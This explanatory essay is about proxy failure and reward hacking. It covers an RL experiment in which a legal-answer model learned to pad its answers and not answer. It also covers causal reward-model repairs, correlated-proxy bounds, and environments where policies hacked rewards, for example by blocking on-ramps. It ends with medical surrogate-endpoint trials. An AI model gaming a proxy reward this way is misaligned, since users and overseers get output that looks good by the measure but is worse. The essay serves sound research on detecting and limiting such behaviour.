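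With 84 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. The drop between steps 15 and 30 could be chance, and a gain of a few points at some early step could have gone unnoticed. Noise of this size can also mislead anyone who relies on early stopping. If the true accuracy were 50% at every checkpoint, the best of ten independent measurements would still be about 8 points too high on average, and a developer could easily mistake it for a peak.

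A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 applied throughout training. At step 45 it was only about 0.00015, while the proxy had gained 0.26 since step 15, so the penalty was far too weak to hold the model back. A heavier penalty would probably have kept the model closer to its starting point and preserved much of its accuracy. But accuracy did not exceed 0.500 at any measured distance, so there is no reason to think that any setting of the penalty would have made the model better than it was before training.

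### The part played by the length limit

Much of the collapse may have a more mundane cause, which is that responses were cut off before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk limited responses to 256 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces), and the answer had to come last. The proxy kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training.

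This is literally displaced effort, because the padding used up the tokens that the answer needed. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish it from a learned preference for not committing to an answer, but that testing the trained model with a larger token limit would do so. The 65.7% accuracy of the surviving answers doesn't help much, because there were only about 35 of them and the confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%. On the 84-question set, the trained model gave five answers and got one right.

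They also offer a proof that never answering is the optimal response to such a proxy. The proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer. But under that assumption, a long response that ends in "Yes" scores the same as a long one that gives no answer. The proof therefore shows only that the proxy doesn't discourage abstention, not that it rewards it. The pressure to abstain more likely comes from the length limit.

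The experiment combines two faults. Training couldn't improve the answers because the causal link was missing, and the length limit made that training harmful. Two of Sahoo and Shenk's suggestions address the limit by asking for the answer first and by capping the reward for length at a point before the response fills the available space. These are bounds, and they would probably prevent most of the collapse. Accuracy would then stay at around 50%, because the number of citations doesn't indicate whether the right answer is yes or no.

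Their other suggestions change the proxy:

- Add a term for correctness. Its weight would have to exceed about 2 to make a short correct answer competitive, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the proxy and the average response late in training scored about 1.0.
- Subtract a penalty of at least 0.5 for a missing answer. This needs no answer key, but it only encourages the model to answer, correctly or not.
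- Count a citation only if it appears in a database of case law.

The database is necessary because checking a citation's form achieves nothing. On the 84 questions, the trained model produced 12 case names, and all of them passed a format check. Five of the 12 were *Boxx v. Long*, which looks like a memorized pattern.

Sahoo and Shenk used one model, one random seed and one set of weights, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other settings.

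### Repairing a reward model with counterfactual pairs

Developers can add a correctness term when somebody can mark answers right or wrong. For open-ended questions, they rely on a reward model, and repairing it means making its scores depend on the features that make an answer good rather than on those that merely accompany good answers.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this by adding artificial examples to the training data. Their method, Crome, first asks a large language model which attributes, such as factual accuracy or relevance, determine the quality of an answer. The same model then rewrites existing answers so that one of these attributes gets better or worse while the rest of the text changes as little as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version in each pair of original and rewrite. Each rewrite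 amounts to an intervention on one attribute, whereas ordinary training data only show which attributes occur together.

A second set of pairs trains the reward model to ignore spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Because neither answer is useful there, they label the pair a tie, and training pushes the two scores together. The answers still differ in length or formatting, so the reward model learns not to score them differently for it. Conveniently, nobody has to list the spurious features in advance.

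On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, Crome raised the accuracy of a model built on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier data-augmentation method reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's gain came from safety questions (77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning questions (85.9% to 94.4%). Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models on inputs altered without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat the baselines on 21 of the 23 alterations, but its accuracy was still about 20% lower on altered inputs than on the originals, compared with 21.5% lower for the earlier method.

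The more relevant test is to push on the repaired proxy. Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and had GPT-4 compare the answers chosen by Crome with those chosen by a standard reward model. At n = 4, Crome won 28% of the comparisons and lost 14%. At n = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Its lead grew because there were fewer ties, but its share of the decided comparisons stayed at 67%. That share should have increased if stronger selection made the standard model's flaws worse but not Crome's. However, n = 32 corresponds to only 2.5 nats, a mild push, so these results don't show where the repaired model would itself start to fail.

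Crome relies on a language model to identify what makes an answer good. Srivastava and colleagues assume that true quality depends only on the attributes the model names, and that the model can change one without disturbing the others. They acknowledge that the second assumption is shaky, because making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The choice of language model seems less critical. Crome's RewardBench accuracy was 85.2% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 80.6% for the standard reward model in that test. But switching models would not catch an attribute that both wrongly identify as important.

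### Separating causal from spurious features inside the model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture of the reward model instead of its data. The method, CausalRM, splits the internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. A second predictor estimates the human preference from the other part, and training removes whatever information makes that estimate accurate. This is meant to put everything relevant to the preference in the first part and leave style and length in the second.

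They then trained a mathematical language model against the repaired reward model and counted correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy on two benchmarks that resemble the training data and on five that don't.

| Reward model | Similar benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reward training) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
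| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

These results are better evidence than reward-model benchmark scores because they measure the goal after the proxy has been pushed. InfoRM, an earlier method that also tries to filter out irrelevant information, did much worse than no reward training at all, so a plausible repair can make things worse.

Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious feature in a set of dialogue data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to preferred and rejected answers at the same rate. Training on the altered data instead of clean data made a standard reward model 11.4 points less accurate and CausalRM 1.7 points less accurate.

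That difference is striking, but the method's definition of "causal" doesn't guarantee it. CausalRM treats as causal whatever predicts the human preference labels, and the planted phrase did predict them. CausalRM also limits how much information the first part can hold, which may have helped keep the phrase out. A feature that really influences the labelers would be harder to exclude. If they consistently prefer flattering answers, flattery does cause the label, and the reward model will reward it even though the developers want honest answers.

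### Corrections that need a list or an assumption about the prompt

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct it while it is in use. They find neurons whose activity tracks any of five features (length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text) and hold those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. The method can correct only for the listed features, and its benefit was uneven. For one reward model, accuracy on pairs in which the shorter answer was better hardly changed, from 77.9% to 78.0%. A simple deduction for length raised it to 85.1% but lowered accuracy on pairs in which the longer answer was better from 95.1% to 93.5%, a loss that the neuron correction avoided.

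Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use no such list in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They train a decoder to reconstruct the question from the answer and use its error as an extra signal when training the reward model, reasoning that if the decoder can recover the question from an answer, the answer must have addressed it. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. The method assumes that spurious features are independent of the question and that staying on topic is part of what makes an answer good. The second assumption fails for dangerous requests, where a refusal is right but can look off-topic, while a harmful answer addresses the question directly. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the signal off when the preferred answer looks much further off-topic than the rejected one.

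## Can a mild push on a non-causal proxy still do good?

The rule that no push helps when the slope is zero applies to someone who sets the proxy directly. Best-of-n sampling and a scout who looks for tall players instead choose among cases that already exist, and a proxy can predict the goal well in those cases without affecting it.

### Picking long answers and padding short ones

Suppose better answers tend to be longer because they contain more information, but making an answer longer doesn't improve it. Quality is a standard normal variable, and length is quality plus independent standard normal noise.

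The longest of 16 answers is, on average, 2.5 units longer than a typical answer. Quality accounts for half the variance in length, so half of that difference reflects quality and the other half is noise. Picking the longest answer therefore raises expected quality by about 1.25 standard deviations. Always picking the best answer would raise it by 1.77, so picking by length achieves 71% of the possible gain.

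Padding a typical answer to make it 2.5 units longer doesn't change its quality. Padding it by half as much doesn't help either.

So Gao and colleagues were too pessimistic about selecting for length when informativeness drives both length and quality, at least if the candidates differ in informativeness. Their own formula for a noisy proxy gives the figure used above, half a unit of quality per unit of length.

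Padding can also make selection less effective. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher who changes only some of the grades makes them less useful as a measure of learning. In the length example, if writers pad their answers by random amounts with a variance of 2, picking the longest of 16 raises quality by only 0.88.

### Why correlation is enough for a small shift

The ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a soft form of selection. Training resembles manipulation because it changes the model that writes the answers, but this solution only reweights answers that the reference policy could already give. As the penalty weakens from infinity, the average value of the goal initially changes in proportion to the covariance between reward and goal among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. If that covariance is positive, a small enough shift improves the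 goal on average, even if the reward measures nothing that causes quality.

For larger shifts, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a lower bound on the change in the goal. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and it doesn't involve causation.

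The bound uses the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the reference:

χ² = Σ (P(x) − P₀(x))² / P₀(x)

Here x is a combination of a state and an action, and P(x) is the share of its time that the new policy spends there, with later steps counting for less. P₀(x) is the same share for the reference policy. Let ΔM and ΔG be the changes in proxy and goal, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

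ΔG ≥ (1/r) · (ΔM − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

To prove the bound, we standardize M and G to have mean zero and variance 1 under the reference policy. M − rG then has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move the mean of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. So ΔM − rΔG is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

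Correlation is enough here because the policy changes only how often each x occurs and leaves its proxy and goal values unchanged. When a long answer becomes more likely, its quality stays the same. Padding replaces the answer with a different one, which may not have the same quality.

In the length example, r = 0.71, and for best-of-n sampling χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table compares the actual gain in quality with the gain the theorem guarantees.

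| Answers to choose from | χ² | Actual gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 5.26 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.25 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 49.25 | 1.77 | −3.47 |

The guarantee runs out after 12 answers, although the actual gain keeps growing. A negative guarantee means only that the correlation no longer rules out a fall in quality. The theorem has to cover every goal with the same correlation, including those for which the longest answers are terrible. In effect, it limits how hard one can push on the proxy and still be guaranteed a gain, even when the proxy has no causal influence on the goal.

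### Where the guarantee fails

The correlation gives almost no information about behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. Suppose the reference policy pads an answer heavily once in a million times, and a new policy always does. Then χ² is about a million, although the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats. With r = 0.71, the proxy would have to rise by more than 700 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain. If the reference policy never pads, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee at all. A policy that learns to pad is therefore formally still reweighting its old answers, but in practice it is manipulating length.

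The correlation also has to hold among the options the policy can choose between. Suppose some questions lead to answers that are both longer and better, but among answers to the same question, the longer ones are worse. Let the question contribute a variance of 3 to both length and quality, and let rambling contribute a variance of 1 to each, adding to length and subtracting equally from quality. Length and quality then have an overall correlation of 0.5. But a model can't choose its questions, and picking the longest of 16 answers to each one lowers quality by 0.88 standard deviations on average. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a related case in which some policy would improve both proxy and goal, but the bound isn't positive for any policy.

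If the correlation is zero or negative, the theorem doesn't apply. This may explain why mild training didn't help Sahoo and Shenk's legal model, since lawyerly style wasn't positively correlated with correctness even before training.

### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which maximizes the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty's strength should be √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

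They tested five environments, each with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a sensible reference policy:

- **Traffic:** a few self-driving cars try to raise average speed, while the true reward is based on commuting time.
- **Pandemic:** a simulated government sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** a controller gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of treatment over the patients' health.
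- **Language model:** a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants, and the proxy pays a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant appears watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
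|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, all five policies did worse than the reference. The traffic policy, for example, learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. With the chi-squared penalty, all five did better than the reference. For glucose, the gain was 86% of what training on the true reward achieved, but for the pandemic it was only 11%.

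The glucose results show why the penalty has to cover states as well as actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer, because there are no later states.

These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best of several penalty strengths, and finding it required the true reward. The results also don't isolate a proxy with no causal influence. Higher speeds, for example, do shorten journeys when nobody blocks the ramps. The tomato environment comes closest, because standing in the sprinkler is plain manipulation, but its proxy also counts the tomatoes that the robot actually waters.

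### Preparing for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extended the method. Their max-min policy maximizes its result under the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound:

ΔG ≥ r·ΔM − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔM²)

The first term is the expected gain if the proxy's errors were unrelated to the goal. In the length example with 16 answers, it is 0.71 × 1.77, the same 1.25 as before. The second term is the most that unfavourable errors could subtract from that gain. Both bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one doesn't extend the range of pushes that are guaranteed to help.

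Liu and colleagues ran both methods in the same five environments. In the table, traffic rewards are in ordinary units and glucose rewards are in thousands. The worst cases are measured in standard deviations from the reference policy and exclude anything the reference policy never did.

| | Reference, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
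|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

In all five environments, the max-min policies had better worst cases and beat the reference policy on true reward, though ORPO earned more true reward in three. In the tomato environment, each trained policy's true reward equaled its proxy reward, so neither collected the sprinkler bonus, though the reference policy collected some of it.

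However, every worst case in the table is negative, so the correlation didn't guarantee any of these improvements. They happened because the true rewards were much more favorable than the worst ones the correlation allows. The training also didn't find the best policy even by its own measure, since copying the reference policy would score exactly zero.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine values of r in each of the four environments other than the language model, and only 13 of the 36 policies beat the reference on true reward. At r = 0.1, all four policies did worse than the reference, even though a low r should keep a policy close to it. A plausible cause is error in the penalty, which a separate network has to estimate from samples.

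Liu and colleagues chose r based on worst-case results, without using the true reward. They also suggest estimating r by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour on the goal itself. With 100 scored cases and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, so a cautious developer would use the lower figure.

### Proxies that are partly causal

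Many proxies influence the goal, but by less than the correlation suggests. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the metric is only one of several causes of the goal. Their example is height above the ground, which raises wind speed. If engineers have mostly built tall masts on windy sites, a taller mast will still help, but by less than their records suggest.

The length example can be changed in the same way. Let informativeness be a standard normal variable, let length be informativeness plus independent noise of equal variance, and let quality be informativeness plus 0.2 times length, perhaps because extra length makes an answer slightly clearer. Among existing answers, each extra unit of length goes with an average increase of 0.7 units in quality. Adding a unit of length without changing informativeness raises quality by only 0.2.

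Suppose lengthening an answer by u units also carries a penalty of 0.05u² because it tries the reader's patience. Someone who trusts the apparent slope of 0.7 adds 7 units and expects to gain 2.45, but actually loses 1.05 because the true slope is 0.2. Adding 2 units gives the best result, a gain of 0.2, and any addition under 4 units helps. With a quadratic penalty like this, pushing to the apparent optimum does harm whenever the true slope is less than half the apparent one.

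So a mild push on a partly causal proxy can still do good. Finding the right size of push requires changing the proxy and measuring how much the outcome changes, because the correlation among existing cases gives a wrong estimate of that effect.

### What the windmills show

Manheim and Garrabrant's remark that moderate interventions can work better than extreme ones doesn't support mild pushes on non-causal proxies, because the windmills in their example do produce power. Moderation helps there because building too many windmills weakens that causal link. Suppose each windmill on a site reduces the output of every windmill there by 0.5% of what a lone one would produce. Ten windmills then produce as much as 9.5 lone ones, a hundred produce as much as 50, and two hundred produce nothing.

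Their other cases differ in the same respect. Drilling test-taking skills can raise the scores on both tests because it acts on a shared cause. Altering the grades has no effect on learning, whether the teacher adds one mark or twenty.

### Limiting harm without any benefit

Mildness can still be useful when pushing on the proxy brings no gain, because it limits expected harm. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and this bound holds under either diagnosis because it doesn't depend on the proxy.

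Suppose one in a thousand of a coach's ordinary training plans puts the players in high heels. A maximizer that ranks plans by the players' measured height always chooses heels. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses them 1% of the time, which is still ten times the ordinary rate. If none of the other high-ranking plans makes the players any better, the quantilizer limits the damage but does no good, and the coach would do better to set q to 1, which ignores measured height.

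When the proxy correlates with the goal, the same limit on probabilities can also guarantee a gain. A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q has a χ² of 1/q − 1. In the original length example, drawing at random from the longest half of the answers raises quality by 0.56 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.13.

### What survives of the claim

Some pushes on a proxy can be safe even when the assumed causal link to the goal is mistaken. Selecting cases with a high proxy value can improve the goal as long as the proxy and the goal correlate among the available options. Manipulating the proxy can also do good if the proxy has some influence on the goal and the push is small enough.

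An action that raises a non-causal proxy may also have a separate benefit. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller may get fitter, but the benefit comes from the exercise and would be the same if nobody measured the proxy. Apart from such side benefits, even a mild push on the proxy does not improve the goal when the push works by manipulation and the proxy has no causal link to the goal.

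## Did the diagnosis change the remedy in two well-tested medical cases?

Doctors often try to change a number on a blood test in the hope of preventing a heart attack years later, so medicine is a good place to test whether the two kinds of proxy failure need different remedies. In a randomized trial, researchers give a randomly chosen group of patients a drug that changes the proxy, then count heart attacks, strokes and deaths in that group and a comparison group. Each trial gives one point on the response curve and measures the goal itself rather than a stand-in such as Gao's gold reward model.

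Like the high heels, though, a drug usually has effects besides changing the number.

### Raising HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) helps cause the deposits that narrow arteries, and several classes of drug that lower LDL cholesterol also prevent heart attacks. People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, by contrast, have fewer heart attacks. *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Lacey, Herrington and colleagues, 2017) describes this correlation as robust and roughly log-linear. The correlation led drug companies to look for ways of raising HDL.

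Their main target was cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) traces the interest in CETP to 1990, when researchers in Japan found people with no measurable CETP, a lot of HDL cholesterol and slightly low LDL cholesterol. Four drugs that block CETP reached large outcome trials. The last column shows how the rate of each trial's main outcome, a mix of heart attacks and related events, differed from the rate on placebo, with 95% confidence intervals.

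| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Events compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | +25% (+9% to +44%) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +25% to +30% | no change | +4% (−7% to +16%) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | −37% | +1% (−8% to +11%) |
| Anacetrapib | about 30,000 | doubled | lower | −9% (−15% to −3%) |

Torcetrapib did the most harm. In its trial, 93 patients on the drug died, compared with 59 on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early. The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg. Later analyses attributed the rise in blood pressure to an increase in the hormone aldosterone, which was unrelated to blocking CETP, so we can learn little about HDL from torcetrapib alone.

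Evacetrapib raised HDL even more without the excess deaths, but it didn't prevent heart attacks either. This is the expected result if raising HDL doesn't itself prevent heart attacks.

Lacey and colleagues call dalcetrapib the purest test of the idea that raising HDL protects the heart, because it left LDL unchanged. It also raised HDL the least of the four drugs. If HDL helped in moderation and did harm only at extreme levels, dalcetrapib should have shown some benefit, but its confidence interval excludes any reduction in events of more than 7%. The drugs differ in too many ways for their results to form a proper response curve, but the results don't resemble one in which benefit rises and then falls.

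Anacetrapib is the exception. In its four-year trial, REVEAL, the drug lowered non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus HDL, so mostly LDL) by 17 mg/dl. Nicholls and Nelson (2025), in *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy*, credit the benefit to that reduction, not to the rise in HDL. The drug builds up in fat tissue, and its maker did not seek approval.

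Evacetrapib is harder to explain, since it lowered LDL too. Armitage and colleagues think the 37% figure overstates the real LDL reduction, because apolipoprotein B, a protein carried by LDL and related particles, fell by only 19%. They estimate that the drug should have prevented about 9% of events, which is just outside the confidence interval. The trial also ended after a median of 28 months, and anacetrapib showed no benefit in its first two years. Short trials could also have missed a slow benefit from HDL. Genetic studies help address this because they cover a whole lifetime.

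### Genes as a natural experiment

Mendelian randomization uses inherited variation in place of a drug. Researchers find gene variants that raise or lower the proxy and check whether carriers have more or less disease. A child inherits a random selection of its parents' variants at conception. A carrier's diet, income or later illness can't have caused the variant, so these don't distort the comparison as they do ordinary correlations. The method is still reliable only when the variant affects the disease through the proxy alone.

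In people of European descent, most CETP variants tend to raise HDL and lower LDL together. Armitage and colleagues describe a study of 58,469 people in which carriers of variants that disable one copy of the gene had 22.6 mg/dl more HDL cholesterol, 12.2 mg/dl less LDL cholesterol and 30% lower odds of coronary heart disease. Either the higher HDL or the lower LDL could explain the lower risk.

Millwood, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Association of CETP Gene Variants With Risk for Vascular and Nonvascular Diseases*, analysed five CETP variants in 151,217 adults in China. The variants raised HDL cholesterol without lowering LDL cholesterol. Age, income, smoking and drinking did not vary significantly with the variants, as expected if people inherit them at random. For every extra 10 mg/dl of HDL cholesterol, the odds of a heart attack or other blockage of the arteries changed by a factor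 of 0.98 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.06).

The average participant had about 48 mg/dl of HDL cholesterol, so 10 mg/dl is an increase of about 21%. That is close to the increase from dalcetrapib, but it lasts from birth. If a benefit merely took longer to appear than dalcetrapib's median follow-up of 31 months, it should have shown up here. More generally, Armitage and colleagues report that the lower risk associated with CETP variants is about what their effect on apolipoprotein B would predict, and that variants with no effect on apolipoprotein B have no effect on risk.

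### The case for blaming the drugs

Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, concluded instead that the compounds were at fault and that a cleaner CETP inhibitor should prevent heart disease. They pooled 15 trials with 79,961 participants and found that the drugs differed markedly in their effects on blood pressure, blood fats and deaths. They argued that if blocking CETP were useless, all the drugs should have failed in the same way.

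This is compatible with HDL being the wrong proxy, because a clean CETP inhibitor could work by lowering LDL. But Schmidt and colleagues also tried to separate the two routes statistically, and their results supported the HDL route. After adjusting for LDL, each standard deviation of extra HDL cholesterol was associated with 15% lower odds of coronary disease. They add that HDL cholesterol is the total carried by several kinds of particle, some associated with higher risk and others with lower.

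The result deserves some weight, but the analysis separated the effects of HDL and LDL using blood measurements in which lower CETP hardly changed LDL cholesterol, so it could attribute little of the effect to LDL. The same variants did lower LDL cholesterol and apolipoprotein B in the study's other data. Replacing LDL cholesterol with apolipoprotein B gave signs that apolipoprotein B carried part of the effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm this. In the Chinese data, a rise in HDL alone had no effect, which also counts against HDL. The case for a mistaken link is therefore strong, though some component of HDL could still matter.

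### A new target for the same class of drugs

According to Nicholls and Nelson, the disappointing trials led developers to pursue CETP inhibitors for their ability to lower LDL rather than to raise HDL. If the failure had been regime breakdown, the sensible response would have been to raise HDL by less.

The result is obicetrapib. In early studies it lowered LDL cholesterol by 40–50% and raised HDL cholesterol by up to 165%, more than any of the four earlier drugs did in their outcome trials. Someone who thought that the earlier drugs had pushed HDL past a safe edge would find that number alarming. For someone who thinks HDL was never the lever, it is a side effect to keep an eye on. (It may not be a harmless one. Schmidt and colleagues found that lower CETP goes with 31% higher odds of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and they suspect HDL is the reason.)

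It is still unknown whether obicetrapib prevents heart attacks. The European Commission approved it in September 2026 because it lowers LDL, so the approval again rests on a proxy. LDL is a better proxy than HDL, because drugs that lower it in other ways have prevented heart attacks in large trials, but torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25% and still killed people. Obicetrapib's outcome trial, PREVAIL, has more than 9,500 patients. In November, the drug's developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), expected the first result in the first quarter of 2027 and, if the trial doesn't stop then, the end of the trial by the end of 2027.

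HDL remains useful for selection, for example when a doctor uses a low reading to help decide which patients need a statin.

### A proxy that passed the genetic test

Genetic evidence has also been misleading, or at least has raised expectations too high. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle. In 2017 Lacey and colleagues contrasted it with HDL, because genetic variants that raise Lp(a) are associated with more heart disease. On that evidence, Lp(a) causes heart disease, and lowering it should help.

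Pelacarsen lowers Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). But Campbell (2026) reports in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* that the drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and related emergencies in 8,323 patients who already had cardiovascular disease.

One possible reason is that a genetic variant acts from birth, while the patients received the drug after their arteries were already diseased. If that is right, lowering Lp(a) helps only when it starts early, and the remedy would be to treat younger people rather than to reduce the dose or choose a new proxy. Nobody has shown this yet, but the result does show that evidence of a causal link doesn't guarantee that a particular treatment will help particular patients.

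### Raising haemoglobin in kidney disease

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce these cells, and damaged kidneys release too little. More than half of people with advanced kidney disease are anaemic, which means a haemoglobin level below 13 g/dl for men or 12 g/dl for women. Anaemic patients die sooner and have more heart failure, strokes and hospital stays than other kidney patients. Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), drugs that act like erythropoietin, can bring haemoglobin back to normal, and doing so seemed a natural treatment.

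Three trials compared a nearly normal target with a lower one in patients who were not on dialysis.

| Trial | Patients | Higher target (g/dl) | Comparison | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 | 13.5 | target of 11.3 | More deaths and cardiovascular events with the higher target (hazard ratio 1.34) |
| CREATE (2006) | 603 | 13 to 15 | target of 10.5 to 11.5 | No significant difference in cardiovascular events |
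| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 | 13 | placebo, with the drug only if haemoglobin fell below 9 | More strokes with the higher target (hazard ratio 1.92) |

CHOIR's hazard ratio of 1.34 means that events occurred at a 34% higher rate, but its confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.74, so the harm could have been slight. CREATE was too small to confirm or rule out a 34% increase. TREAT, by far the largest trial, found no clear difference in its combined measure of deaths and cardiovascular events, but 101 patients in the treated group had strokes, compared with 53 on placebo.

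Babitt, Berns and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Executive Summary of the KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline* that ESAs do reduce fatigue and the need for blood transfusions, and modestly improve quality of life. Randomized trials have not shown any other benefit.

The effect of raising haemoglobin therefore depends on the goal. It reduces the need for transfusions, but the trials found either no change in strokes and heart attacks or more of them. For a patient who cares about both goals, the overall benefit rises and then falls as haemoglobin increases. This pattern resembles regime breakdown, but two separate effects may be producing it.

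### The cap that guidelines adopted

KDIGO, an international body that writes guidelines for kidney disease, advised in 2012 against using ESAs to keep haemoglobin above 11.5 g/dl in most adults. The current guideline, from 2026, keeps that ceiling. Babitt and colleagues give the target as 11.5 g/dl or less, typically 10 to 11.5. They chose it to balance the benefits of higher haemoglobin against the risks. High blood pressure is more common at haemoglobin targets above 11.5 g/dl, and vascular events at still higher targets.

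The ceiling lets treatment raise hemoglobin, but only to a level that leaves a margin below the targets where the trials found harm. Those targets were 13 g/dl or more, and the ceiling is 1.5 g/dl lower, close to the targets that CHOIR and CREATE used for comparison. Because of this margin, the ceiling could be set without knowing exactly where the harm begins.

The guideline also advises doctors to avoid raising haemoglobin by more than about 1 g/dl in two weeks, and to cut the dose by 25–50% if it rises that fast. It advises against starting treatment at the first sign of anaemia. For patients on dialysis, KDIGO (2026) suggests waiting until haemoglobin falls to between 9 and 10 g/dl. The guideline's chairs still describe the best targets as uncertain.

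### Is the harm in the blood or in the drug?

The trials assigned patients to haemoglobin targets, and doctors used more of the drug to reach the higher ones. Patients with higher targets therefore had both higher haemoglobin levels and larger doses, and either could have caused the strokes. High haemoglobin might do harm, perhaps by making the blood thicker. Large doses might also do harm whatever the haemoglobin level, for example by raising blood pressure or promoting clots.

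If the haemoglobin level does the harm, doctors should cap it, and switching to another drug won't help. If the drug dose does the harm, doctors should limit it or find another way to raise haemoglobin, and a higher level reached safely might be fine.

One patient may reach a haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dl on a small dose, while another needs a very large dose to reach 10.5. The first is at greater risk if the haemoglobin level is dangerous, but the second is at greater risk if the dose is. A ceiling on haemoglobin would protect the first patient but not the second, whose level is already within the target range.

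It is hard to tell from stroke rates alone whether high doses cause strokes. Patients who need high doses often have inflammation, blood loss or too little iron, and these conditions can cause harm of their own. Dose would then predict strokes even if it didn't cause them.

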